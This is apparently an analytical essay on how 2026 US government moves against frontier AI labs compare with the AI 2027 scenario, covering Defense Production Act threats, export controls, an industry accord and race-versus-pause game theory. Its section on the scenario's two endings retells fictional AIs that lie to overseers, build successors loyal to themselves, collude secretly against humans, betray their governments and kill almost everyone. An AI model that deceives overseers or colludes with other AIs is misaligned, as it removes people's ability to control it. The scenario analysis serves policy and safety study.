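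All this requires the company to cooperate. OpenBrain keeps officials informed because it sees the executive branch as almost the only body that could stop it. A contract gives the government much less power over a company that is willing to lose the contract.

### The plan to give OpenBrain half the world's compute

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 could let officials act without a company's consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes two of its powers. The president can compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president might therefore order cloud companies to serve one lab ahead of every other customer. The lab's rivals could then lose access to the chips they need to train frontier models. The result could resemble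 nationalisation even though the labs' ownership had not changed.

In AI 2027, the White House prepares to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's 10 per cent. The additional 30 percentage points would come from the 50 held by other American companies.

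At the end of 2025, the government could not have given one lab half the world's compute by taking chips only from its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 per cent of the AI chips then running. The government would also have had to take chips that ran search engines, advertising and other companies' software. The plan is easier in the scenario because Dean expected the five leading American developers to use 65 per cent of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

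The story never shows whether a court would allow the plan. The companies that would lose their data centres are among the richest in the world, and a court could suspend the transfer for months while it considered their case. At OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, even a short delay could defeat the plan's purpose.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 an American official did threaten to use the DPA against a frontier lab, but he wanted access to its model on his own terms. The Pentagon signed large contracts with frontier labs in mid-2025, more than a year before it expands its work with OpenBrain in AI 2027. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling that summer.

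Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. The American Security Project says the memo came soon after reports that the military had used Claude in its operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

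Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept, warning that he would otherwise invoke the DPA. Anthropic wrote that the department had also threatened to remove it from military systems and designate it a "supply chain risk", a label it said the government had never applied to an American company. The threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the DPA implied that the military could not do without Claude, while the "supply chain risk" label implied that Claude was too risky to use.

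Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the strength of the Pentagon's legal case depended on what it demanded. An order to supply the existing Claude under different terms would be fairly close to an ordinary priority order for steel or vaccines. An order to train a version without its safeguards would be harder to defend, since Anthropic would have to make a product it did not sell. No court settled the matter, because by Friday the administration had dropped the DPA threat and instead announced the designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products.

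The designation was narrower than the threat suggested. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and so left most customers unaffected. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported in June that other parts of the government, including the NSA, were still working with Anthropic despite the ban.

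Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform military tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

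In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the two judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

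If the ruling of 25 September stands, the government can exclude a lab from defence work partly because of how the lab might design its model. This gives officials more influence over labs that want military customers, but it does not let them run a lab. Anthropic remained at the frontier after it lost the Pentagon's business.

### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

Anthropic itself chose to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The government's main response was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reported that concern about Mythos led to the order.

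The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the agencies to write classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

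The order extended an existing practice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, already tested major developers' models before release, under voluntary agreements dating from the Biden administration. The NSA's new role moved part of this work from a standards agency to an intelligence agency. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

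### The 18-day licence requirement

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out a mandatory licence under its own framework, the Commerce Department used another law to impose one on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

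The two sides disagreed about the danger, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. It added that the government already knew of these flaws and that other public models could find them too.

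The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence organizations. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not the model itself, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A Harvard Law Review essay predicted the department would reply that distillation makes access almost equivalent to possession.

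On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 with extra safeguards against hacking, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview in April, but by late June the government was approving the first users of Mythos 5. Mayer Brown describes another developer that released its new models first to a small group at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials. For a few weeks, the federal government had something close to a licensing system for the strongest models, although Congress had not voted for one.

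Neither main scenario includes licensing. Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion, and the government in AI 2027 acts through its contract with OpenBrain. The June letter was faster than anything that government does before October 2027. It shut out Anthropic's foreign staff within hours, whereas clearances in AI 2027 take up to two months. The scenarios may therefore have underestimated how much an administration can do with old laws, at least until a court intervenes.

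### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The vice president presented it as reflecting the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

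The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A safety-monitoring team of its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | An agreement with an outside auditor |
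| 31 December 2026 | A public timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by a committee of independent directors (a target only) |

The companies choose their own auditors, and the audits have no deadline. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before any outsider had examined a model. The board committee is much weaker than the Oversight Committee in AI 2027. Company directors who answer to shareholders sit on it, while the fictional committee includes government employees who help decide whether research continues.

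The government could also become a part-owner of the labs. Puresource News, a minor site, reports that Trump has shown interest in discussing government stakes in the major AI companies. Buying stakes from willing companies would avoid the legal problem of seizure, and even a small stake could give officials access to information that an audit might miss.

### Why the government acted

In the scenarios, the government takes control of US labs because of theft, signs of misalignment, and fear of a powerful company. The events of 2026 only partly fit this pattern.

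| US measure | What prompted it | Nearest motive in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, March | Anthropic's limits on military use | Fear of private control over a military technology |
| Executive order, 2 June | Mythos's hacking ability | Officials' alarm at what a new model can do |
| Export letter, 12 June | A reported way past Fable's safeguards | Misuse of a released model, a minor theme in both |
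| Accord, September | Concern about the safety of models | Misalignment, in part |

Hacking ability was the most important cause, and both scenarios anticipated it. Aschenbrenner named it as a possible shock, and in AI 2027, Agent-2's hacking skills first make AI an urgent matter for the White House. The real alarm came about ten months earlier than the fictional one.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command better than his argument about security. Hegseth objected to a company deciding how the armed forces could use a model, and did not accuse Anthropic of losing secrets to China. In AI 2027, the White House similarly fears that OpenBrain's aims may differ from the country's. But the scenario's Oversight Committee exists to impose more restrictions, while the real government was demanding fewer restrictions on its own use of AI.

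None of the four measures was a response to theft, although officials were worried about distillation by Chinese companies. The two governments' positions also differ because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. The order, the letter and the staged releases in 2026 all concerned who could use a model outside the lab, and only the letter's rule on foreign employees affected work inside it. A lab that kept its strongest model for its own research could therefore avoid most of these controls. Britain has a similar problem in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has promised to show the UK's AI Security Institute its models before "deployment" but counts only external releases as deployment.

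Personal and political conflict played a larger part in 2026 than in either scenario. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the restrictions on Anthropic. The California judge had this conflict in mind when she found retaliation. In the scenarios, the government argues internally and then acts as one, whereas the real government banned Anthropic's products, kept using them at the NSA, cut off the company's customers and relented within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach "volatile".

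### Would officials hold back?

One objection to the scenarios is that no president would risk damaging the companies that keep America ahead. Trump made this argument himself when he cancelled the signing of a stronger version of the June order, planned for 21 May, saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web reports that the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the change followed calls from Sacks and technology leaders. The president in AI 2027 also listens to advisers from the industry when he decides against nationalisation.

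Competition with China can therefore lead officials to take more control of the labs or less. Aschenbrenner thought it would force them to merge the labs and guard their secrets, but in May 2026 the president gave it as his reason for doing less. The outcome probably depends on whether officials think competition among private companies makes America strong. If they do, they will protect the companies' freedom, though a major theft could persuade them that this freedom was helping China.

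The Trump administration was reluctant to make general rules, but it acted suddenly against one company. Its Commerce Department had two of the world's most advanced models switched off 22 days after Trump cancelled the signing. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that officials can abandon their caution quickly, but they reversed the decision after 18 days. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and a merger of the labs would disrupt far more customers than the suspension did.

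The Project would also require more agreement than existed in late 2026. The labs would have to merge while competing for customers, and one of the strongest was fighting the Pentagon in court. The government could more easily favour a single lab, as in AI 2027, but the accord gave six companies the same terms.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In AI 2027, legislators respond to the leaked memo by subpoenaing officials and OpenBrain's leaders. The change of control makes this more plausible, because committees controlled by the opposition are much more likely to issue such subpoenas.

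Members of Congress may also resist the use of emergency powers against AI companies. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the Defense Production Act (DPA) so that the administration could "extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that misuse would destroy bipartisan support for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Most of the DPA's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so these objections could limit what a president can do in a later crisis.

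People in several camps support a proper licensing law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a clear process, and Anthropic said after the June letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. House Democrat Pramila Jayapal criticised the episode as ad hoc enforcement (S&P Global). Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

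Trump would still have to sign such a law, unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto. He has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Divided government is a much greater obstacle to The Project than to AI 2027's committee, which needs only a contract and a willing lab. The Project would need a Democratic Congress to give trillions of dollars to an AGI programme under Trump's command.

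## The argument that neither side can afford to slow down

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee takes charge of OpenBrain and must immediately decide whether to stop using Agent-4, as the company's safety researchers want. Other researchers and executives argue that the evidence of misalignment is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead. Their argument has four premises: that a lead of months becomes decisive power, that the rival is close, that the rival will not stop, and that nobody could verify an agreement in time.

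### Two votes and two endings

The AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each decision. The committee votes 6–4 either way, so whether humanity survives depends on how two members vote.

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. During 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart persuade each government that the other is building terrifying weapons, while secretly agreeing to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which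 both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead them to vote to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up. The president has by then used the Defense Production Act to close the five trailing American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders don't sue, because they get a place in the merged project. OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent and slowly regains its lead.

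China asks again for a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply, so they do nothing. In July 2028 China's AI secretly offers to betray China to the American AI, Safer-4. The two AIs divide the resources of space and write a decoy treaty for the public. Two years later the Chinese government falls as its own AI sabotages its defence.

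Neither ending fully supports the argument. China offers to stop in both, and in the slowdown ending America gives up its entire lead and still finishes ahead. It succeeds because it has far more chips than China and because its researchers build a trustworthy model in about three months. If it had lacked either advantage, the slowdown might have left China ahead.

### What two months are worth

In August 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times faster, so its two-month lead equals 50 months of research at the ordinary pace. If AI only doubled the pace, the same lead would equal four months. Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic research does, because AI does not speed up the supply of chips.

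| Leader's multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic research in a two-month lead | Ordinary AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 25 | 50 months | 26 months |

The actual multiplier in late 2026 was near the top row. The AI 2027 team estimated in November that two months of progress were worth about 3.4 months at the old pace. American labs led by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and that lead gave the United States no decisive power over China. So at a multiplier of 2, a committee could give up two months for safety tests and lose little of military importance.

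Even with a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain would not necessarily lose its lead as soon as it paused. DeepCent's multiplier is 10, so it would need five months to match OpenBrain's last 50 months' worth of research. If its multiplier rose to 25 as its models improved, it might need little more than two. OpenBrain could therefore stop completely for between two and five months before DeepCent caught up, which takes about two months in the slowdown ending.

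A country also has to turn a lead in research into a lead in weapons, which takes factories and time. American forces do not defeat China in either ending of AI 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain is three months ahead in late 2027, but by 2029 the United States and China are both heavily armed, and their AIs compromise because neither wants to fight. In the slowdown ending, China falls because its own AI betrays it.

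In *AI and International Security* (2026), OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues treat decisive advantage as an open question. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which could expose the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, but over a decade rather than a few months. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that the military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb the technology. Cyberattacks are the best counterexample, since a state with much better hacking AI could use it the same day.

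### Could defence keep pace?

The first premise also assumes that other people's defences stay roughly as they are. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has long promoted defensive technology, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this contradicts the scenario's own account of technology. If AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, he says, people should also have much better protection against an attack in 2030.

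He starts with the biological weapons that end the race scenario. Cleaner air might cut transmission of a disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. A disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one on average and die out. He expects defenders to gain the advantage in cybersecurity, because developers could run the best bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it. He also wants people to have their own AI assistants that warn them of manipulation.

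These defences might not defeat every attack, but Buterin argues that a good chance of making an attack partly fail might be enough to deter it. He concludes that a single dominant AI is dangerous even if a well-meaning country built it, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Racing to beat China would make that outcome more likely.

His case depends on the second-best AI staying close to the best, and he accepts that defence is unrealistic if one side gets very far ahead. It also depends on how quickly defences can be installed, since air filters have to go into millions of buildings, while a lab can copy a new model in hours. He admits that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timetable, though in AI 2027 robots could do much of the installation. If the multiplier stays low for several years, his argument becomes much stronger.

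### What a close rival does to safety

Published estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about one to eight months, so the second premise is reasonable. But Chinese labs stay close partly by copying American models and methods, and if the leader stopped, they would have less to copy. This would not help OpenBrain much in October 2027, because DeepCent already has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

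A close rival also gives the leader a reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

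They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes 20 per cent of full precautions and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The next table gives the average risk when μ is 1.

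| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

In this model, the theft of Agent-2 makes a disaster more likely even if China never overtakes OpenBrain, because it shrinks the lead that gives OpenBrain time to be careful. Better intelligence about the rival's progress can also increase the danger. The exact percentages mean little, since the model assumes that safety always reduces speed and that the teams cannot make an agreement.

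### Would China stop?

China makes its first overtures to American diplomats in August 2027, before the committee exists. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to propose a pause, so the offers alone do not prove that China would comply. But in the race ending, the president refuses because America is ahead, not because he expects China to cheat.

A real version of the dispute began in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence shortly after the call, and that the American Enterprise Institute concluded in its reply that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous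 advantage to China".

That is a serious objection to America stopping alone. It is weak evidence that China would refuse a mutual pause, because one company's plans do not show what the Chinese government wants, and official statements are unclear. American voters might welcome a pause. In a poll by the institute, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, which makes the public pressure in the slowdown ending plausible.

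### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether two rivals can both stop depends on how much each would gain by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each side wants to pause if it expects the other to pause. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The two games in this table differ in only one number.

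| Outcome for one country | Its value in a prisoner's dilemma | Its value in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 | 10 |
| It races while the rival pauses | 12 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The stag-hunt values come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first country to have superintelligence could dominate every other. A rival that believed this might attack before the project finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on that paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. An AI that could defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that built it if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people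 in charge could overpower their own government, so America might lose its democracy despite winning the race.

These dangers explain why Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a value of only 2. But a country with no competitor could take its time over safety, which would make racing alone more attractive than they assume. They could reply that the rival might still attack and the winners might still seize power at home. If those risks are small, the value could rise above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

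They also accept that, without an agreement, a rational state might race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If both outcomes would be equally disastrous, building is the safer choice. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10 per cent would make holding back safer.

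Roussel and colleagues add unequal rivals and uncertainty to the analysis. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, a country certain to finish first should prefer to lose safely only if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good (0.85 ÷ 0.15). When the rivals are almost level and do not fear a catastrophe enough, both race. In another case, the leader pauses, which gives the follower a chance to overtake. This resembles the slowdown ending, where DeepCent continues although China suspects its own model is misaligned. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are limited at present but are becoming more favourable as people take the risk more seriously.

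### Could anyone verify an agreement in time?

In a stag hunt, pausing can be a country's better choice even if it is not certain that its rival will pause too. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

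Their conclusion depends on how bad it would be to stop alone. If stopping alone meant permanent subjection, valued at −20 instead of 0, *p* would have to exceed 72 per cent. Since they assume that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival, the higher threshold seems closer to the one a government would use.

The AI Futures Project describes four ways to check compliance.

| Method | What inspectors or agencies do | Main weakness |
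|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs | A well-guarded site could escape notice |
| Switching off chips | Confirm that data centres are idle | Both countries lose the use of expensive chips |
| Monitoring devices | Enclose each chip with hardware that reports what it is doing | Someone might tamper with the device |
| AI lie detection | Question officials about cheating | The technology is not good enough, and politicians dislike it |

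Both governments would expect the other to hide some chips. But a secret site with 5 per cent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast as the full project. If the full project worked at 25 times the ordinary human pace, the secret one would work at about 1.25 times that pace, and would need 40 months to do 50 months of research. A short pause could therefore survive some cheating, but over many years the country that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

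Inspections can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research attributing the rarity of arms control to this problem, but they expect it to be manageable for superintelligence, because such a project would need the largest data centres and would be easy to tell from civilian AI. That distinction is less clear than they suggest, since labs in 2026 use the same kinds of chips, and often the same models, to serve customers and to do research. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

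The time needed to implement a treaty is a further problem. In the slowdown ending, both countries need several months to replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AIs, even with superintelligent help. Switching chips off is much faster, so two governments could start by idling their data centres and install monitoring devices during the pause, provided they had designed and tested the devices beforehand.

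### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Employees of the frontier labs asked for this kind of preparation in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

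Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone. If the labs really are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will need penalties as well as better monitoring, because each would cheat even if it knew the others had slowed down. The signatures suggest that many staff see the situation as closer to a stag hunt, in which they would accept a slower pace if they could trust their rivals to keep to it.

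Amodei went further in September, calling for a slowdown and proposing a three-part plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning.

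In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation. Labs would have to assess risks and accept outside tests, and the government could block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but he also suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

How far that wait would set a lab back depends on the multiplier. Suppose a lab's new model gives a multiplier of 25 and its old one 10. If the lab used the old model for 60 to 90 days, it would lose 30 to 45 months of ordinary research, which the new model could make up in about five to eight weeks. A delay of that length would erase most of OpenBrain's two-month lead. With multipliers of 2 and 1.5, the delay would be only two to three weeks. Such a rule would therefore delay a lab least before AI speeds up research dramatically, and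 a government that waits for clearer danger would find the rule much harder to accept unless China adopted it too.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. Costly tests would be easier for Anthropic than for a small competitor, but this does not show that the tests are unnecessary. A waiting period would also burden the leading lab more than a lab with no stronger model to hold back.

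American antitrust law could make even a voluntary slowdown difficult. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every lab to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

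Talks between the US and Chinese governments have progressed earlier than in AI 2027. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could help the two countries respond to a rogue AI, but neither government has announced a limit on research or a way to inspect the other's data centres.

Wider agreements are even weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement covers neither government in the supposed race.

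On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. His deadline falls in November 2027, a month after the committee's vote in AI 2027.

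## Sabotage, strikes on data centres and Taiwan

A government that fears losing the race and cannot negotiate an end to it may try to damage its rival's AI project. In AI 2027, both governments consider this, but neither goes beyond cyberattacks before the Oversight Committee votes in October 2027.

### How the conflict escalates in AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's story, Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan as early as mid-2026 to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. The American cyberattacks that follow the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 do no serious immediate damage, because much of China's compute is by then in the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), which has no outside connections. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

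In August, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, doves suggest stealing the weights again, perhaps by breaking into a data centre, while hawks want action against Taiwan. In October, OpenBrain's executives argue against a slowdown. They accept that the US could keep its lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, but think this would probably take physical strikes, which seem extreme and unlikely.

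Most of these steps are preparations, and armed forces prepare for many wars they never fight. A real Pentagon plan of this kind would be weak evidence that anyone meant to use it, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

### How much sabotage could slow a rival

Dean estimated how much each side's attacks would slow the other, defining "slowdown" as the share of a rival's progress multiplier that the attacks prevent. He based his estimates largely on each side's "hacking horizon", the length of task its AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a top five-person team would need.

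| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US attacks slow DeepCent by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon, hours | 5 | 24 | 400 | 200,000 |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon, hours | 2 | 10 | 100 | 4,000 |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |

In December 2027, DeepCent's multiplier is 200 and OpenBrain's is 1,000, so OpenBrain does research five times as fast. Without attacks by either side, the multipliers would have been about 333 (200 ÷ 0.6) and 1,053, and OpenBrain would still have been about three times as fast. Most of OpenBrain's advantage comes from better models and more chips.

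In one example, Dean writes that Chinese attacks cut OpenBrain's multiplier in August from 27.78 to 25, a slowdown of 10 per cent, but his table gives 3 per cent. He seems to have used the figure for American attacks on DeepCent.

The large December figure is based on one question in the January 2025 poll, which had ten participants and a 90 per cent response rate. Participants were asked to imagine a cyberwar in which China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and to estimate how long the American AI's horizon would have to be for sabotage to add at least a month to the US lead within three months. The group's answer was 23.2 days. Dean read this as a required advantage of 10 to 50 times. Losing one month in three is a slowdown of about 33 per cent, and OpenBrain's advantage reaches 50 times in December, so he put the slowdown a little higher, at 40 per cent.

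The answer probably does not apply at that level. The participants compared horizons of one day and 23 days, whereas Dean compares 4,000 hours and 200,000 hours. An AI with a 4,000-hour horizon could find and repair most weaknesses in its own data centre, which might leave even a much better attacker with little to exploit. Dean himself expected the advantage to shift towards defence during 2028.

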